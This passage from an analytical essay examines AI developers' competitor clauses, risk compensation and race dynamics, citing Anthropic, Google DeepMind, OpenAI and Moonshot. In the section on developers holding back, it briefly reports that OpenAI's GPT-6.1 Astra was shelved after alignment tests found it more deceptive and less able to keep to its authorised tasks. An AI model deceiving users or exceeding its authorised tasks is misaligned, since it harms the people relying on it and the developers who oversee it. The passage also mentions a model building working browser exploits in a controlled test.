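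The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Its stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them, because these protections achieve little if only one developer uses them.

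Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Time reported that the new version commits the company to delaying development if it both considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Because the lead changes within weeks, the first condition may seldom hold for long.

The argument that one more unsafe system adds little risk holds for only some dangers. Suppose a rival's unprotected system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a developer's own system has a 4% chance with safeguards and 10% without them. If the danger is a criminal who needs only one capable model, the rival's model is enough, and the total risk stays at about 10% whether or not the developer keeps its safeguards. If each system can fail independently, dropping the safeguards raises the total from 13.6% to 19%. The clauses therefore make the most sense for misuse and the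 least for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own system.

Open-weight models make the first case a practical concern. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If open models are six to seven months behind on such skills, a closed developer that restricts a new hacking ability keeps it from most attackers for about that long, and software companies can repair weaknesses in the meantime. But the restriction helps less if open models catch up sooner, while the developer starts losing customers at once.

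These clauses can also spread weaker safeguards from one developer to another. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because a second has, a third may use that to justify doing the same. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows such a chain, since each relaxation has to stop short of the one before. It does not prevent the chain, because it sets no minimum for how much more protective OpenAI has to be.

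None of this is risk compensation in the sense of offsetting a safety gain. A rival's recklessness triggers the clauses, rather than a safer technology, so a developer could use one even when no safety technique had improved. In that case, as with the spectators at the racetrack, there would be no safety gain to offset.

### Two developers that held back

Developers have also given up performance for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

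OpenAI did this while it was second in revenue and roughly level in ability, the position in which the contest models predict the strongest temptation to cut corners. The decision is evidence that competition leaves developers some room for caution. But business customers would soon notice an agent that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, so this kind of fault could also lose OpenAI business. OpenAI might have acted differently over a danger that its customers could not see.

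Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web in October 2026. The victims of a cyberattack are mostly not Moonshot's customers, so the company gained little commercially from the change. It also seems to have lost little, since Willison reports that the model scored above every closed model but one on a leading index of general ability. Even after the filtering, the new model is much better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33%.

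These three scores are not enough to calculate an offset. Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. Filtering took away 9.5, so 83% of the gain in hacking skill remained. But that percentage measures skill instead of the chance of harm, and it compares two generations of models, which would have differed anyway. An offset would require Moonshot to have released a more capable model, or released it more widely, because the filtering made it safer. Moonshot had already planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, so it may well have published these weights too without any filtering.

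OpenAI's case has the same gap. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra carried a 10% risk of some serious failure and GPT-6.2 Astra carries a 6% risk. If OpenAI's fixes could only have reduced the risk to 6%, the offset is zero. If they would have reduced it to 3%, but OpenAI used the difference to give the model more ability or more freedom to act, the offset is 43%. An outsider would see the same two releases in both cases. The actual risks of the two models are also unknown, and the tests may have revealed the danger without making any system safer.

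Restraint is also easier to see than risk compensation. Journalists report it when a company shelves a model, but a model released only because a new safeguard reassured the company looks like any other launch. Public examples will therefore show more restraint than compensation, even if compensation is more common.

Developers could supply the missing number. Before adopting a new safeguard, a company could record which system it would release without it, with what permissions and at what estimated risk (R₀). It could then estimate the risk of the same system with the safeguard (R₁) and, after release, the risk of the system it actually released (R₂). These estimates would cover only the developer's own response, and rivals might also react, but even a few such records would be better evidence than all the release decisions so far.

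### What a short delay does to the race

As in the models of leaders and followers, when followers are only a few months behind, a lead is worth less but more developers stay close enough to win.

Gan's formula for the reduction in cumulative hazard that racing labs require before they accept another month of delay can show how the two effects compare. A higher requirement means a faster race. With Gan's discount rate and decisiveness, adding two close rivals to the original three gives:

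| Labs | Prize spread | Required reduction in hazard, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 16.3% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 31.3% |

If the followers join the race without changing the prize spread, the requirement almost doubles. The race becomes calmer than before only if they also reduce the spread from 0.5 to below about 0.23. The observed spread between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.10 to 0.26, which is around or below that level. But this figure can't be put directly into the formula, because it describes how two companies divide current sales, while the formula uses the spread for a whole takeoff period. Customers who switch readily also make the contest more decisive, which counteracts the effect of a small spread.

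The fall in the value of a lead should dominate when followers take the leader's income soon after they match its ability. Closed rivals seem to do this. Open-weight models take less income directly, since they have 19% of the usage but only 4% of the spending, though they may have a larger effect by forcing everyone else to cut prices. The fall is also more likely to dominate if customers can easily leave once a rival matches the leader, and if a developer that comes second can still cover its costs.

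The effect of the extra rivals should dominate when being first brings something a follower cannot take back three months later, such as customers who build a model into their systems for years or research that speeds itself up. The last row of the table is the extreme case, in which five labs are close together and the first to finish keeps everything. A short delay then offers no relief, because it reflects only how many companies could still win, not how soon the prize wears off. New rivals with little to lose, or with dangerous systems of their own, would make matters worse in either case.

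The length of the delay also matters. If it fell to zero, as under full publication in Gan's simulation, there would be no lead to race for. A delay of two to seven months is long enough for a leader to earn money from its lead and use its private model to help build the next one, but too short for it to pause for half a year and still expect to be ahead. For an ordinary product release, the market evidence suggests that cutting corners would gain developers only a few months of extra income. But if they came to believe that the next release would automate their research, those few months could look like their only chance to win, and today's revenue shares would give them little reason to slow down.
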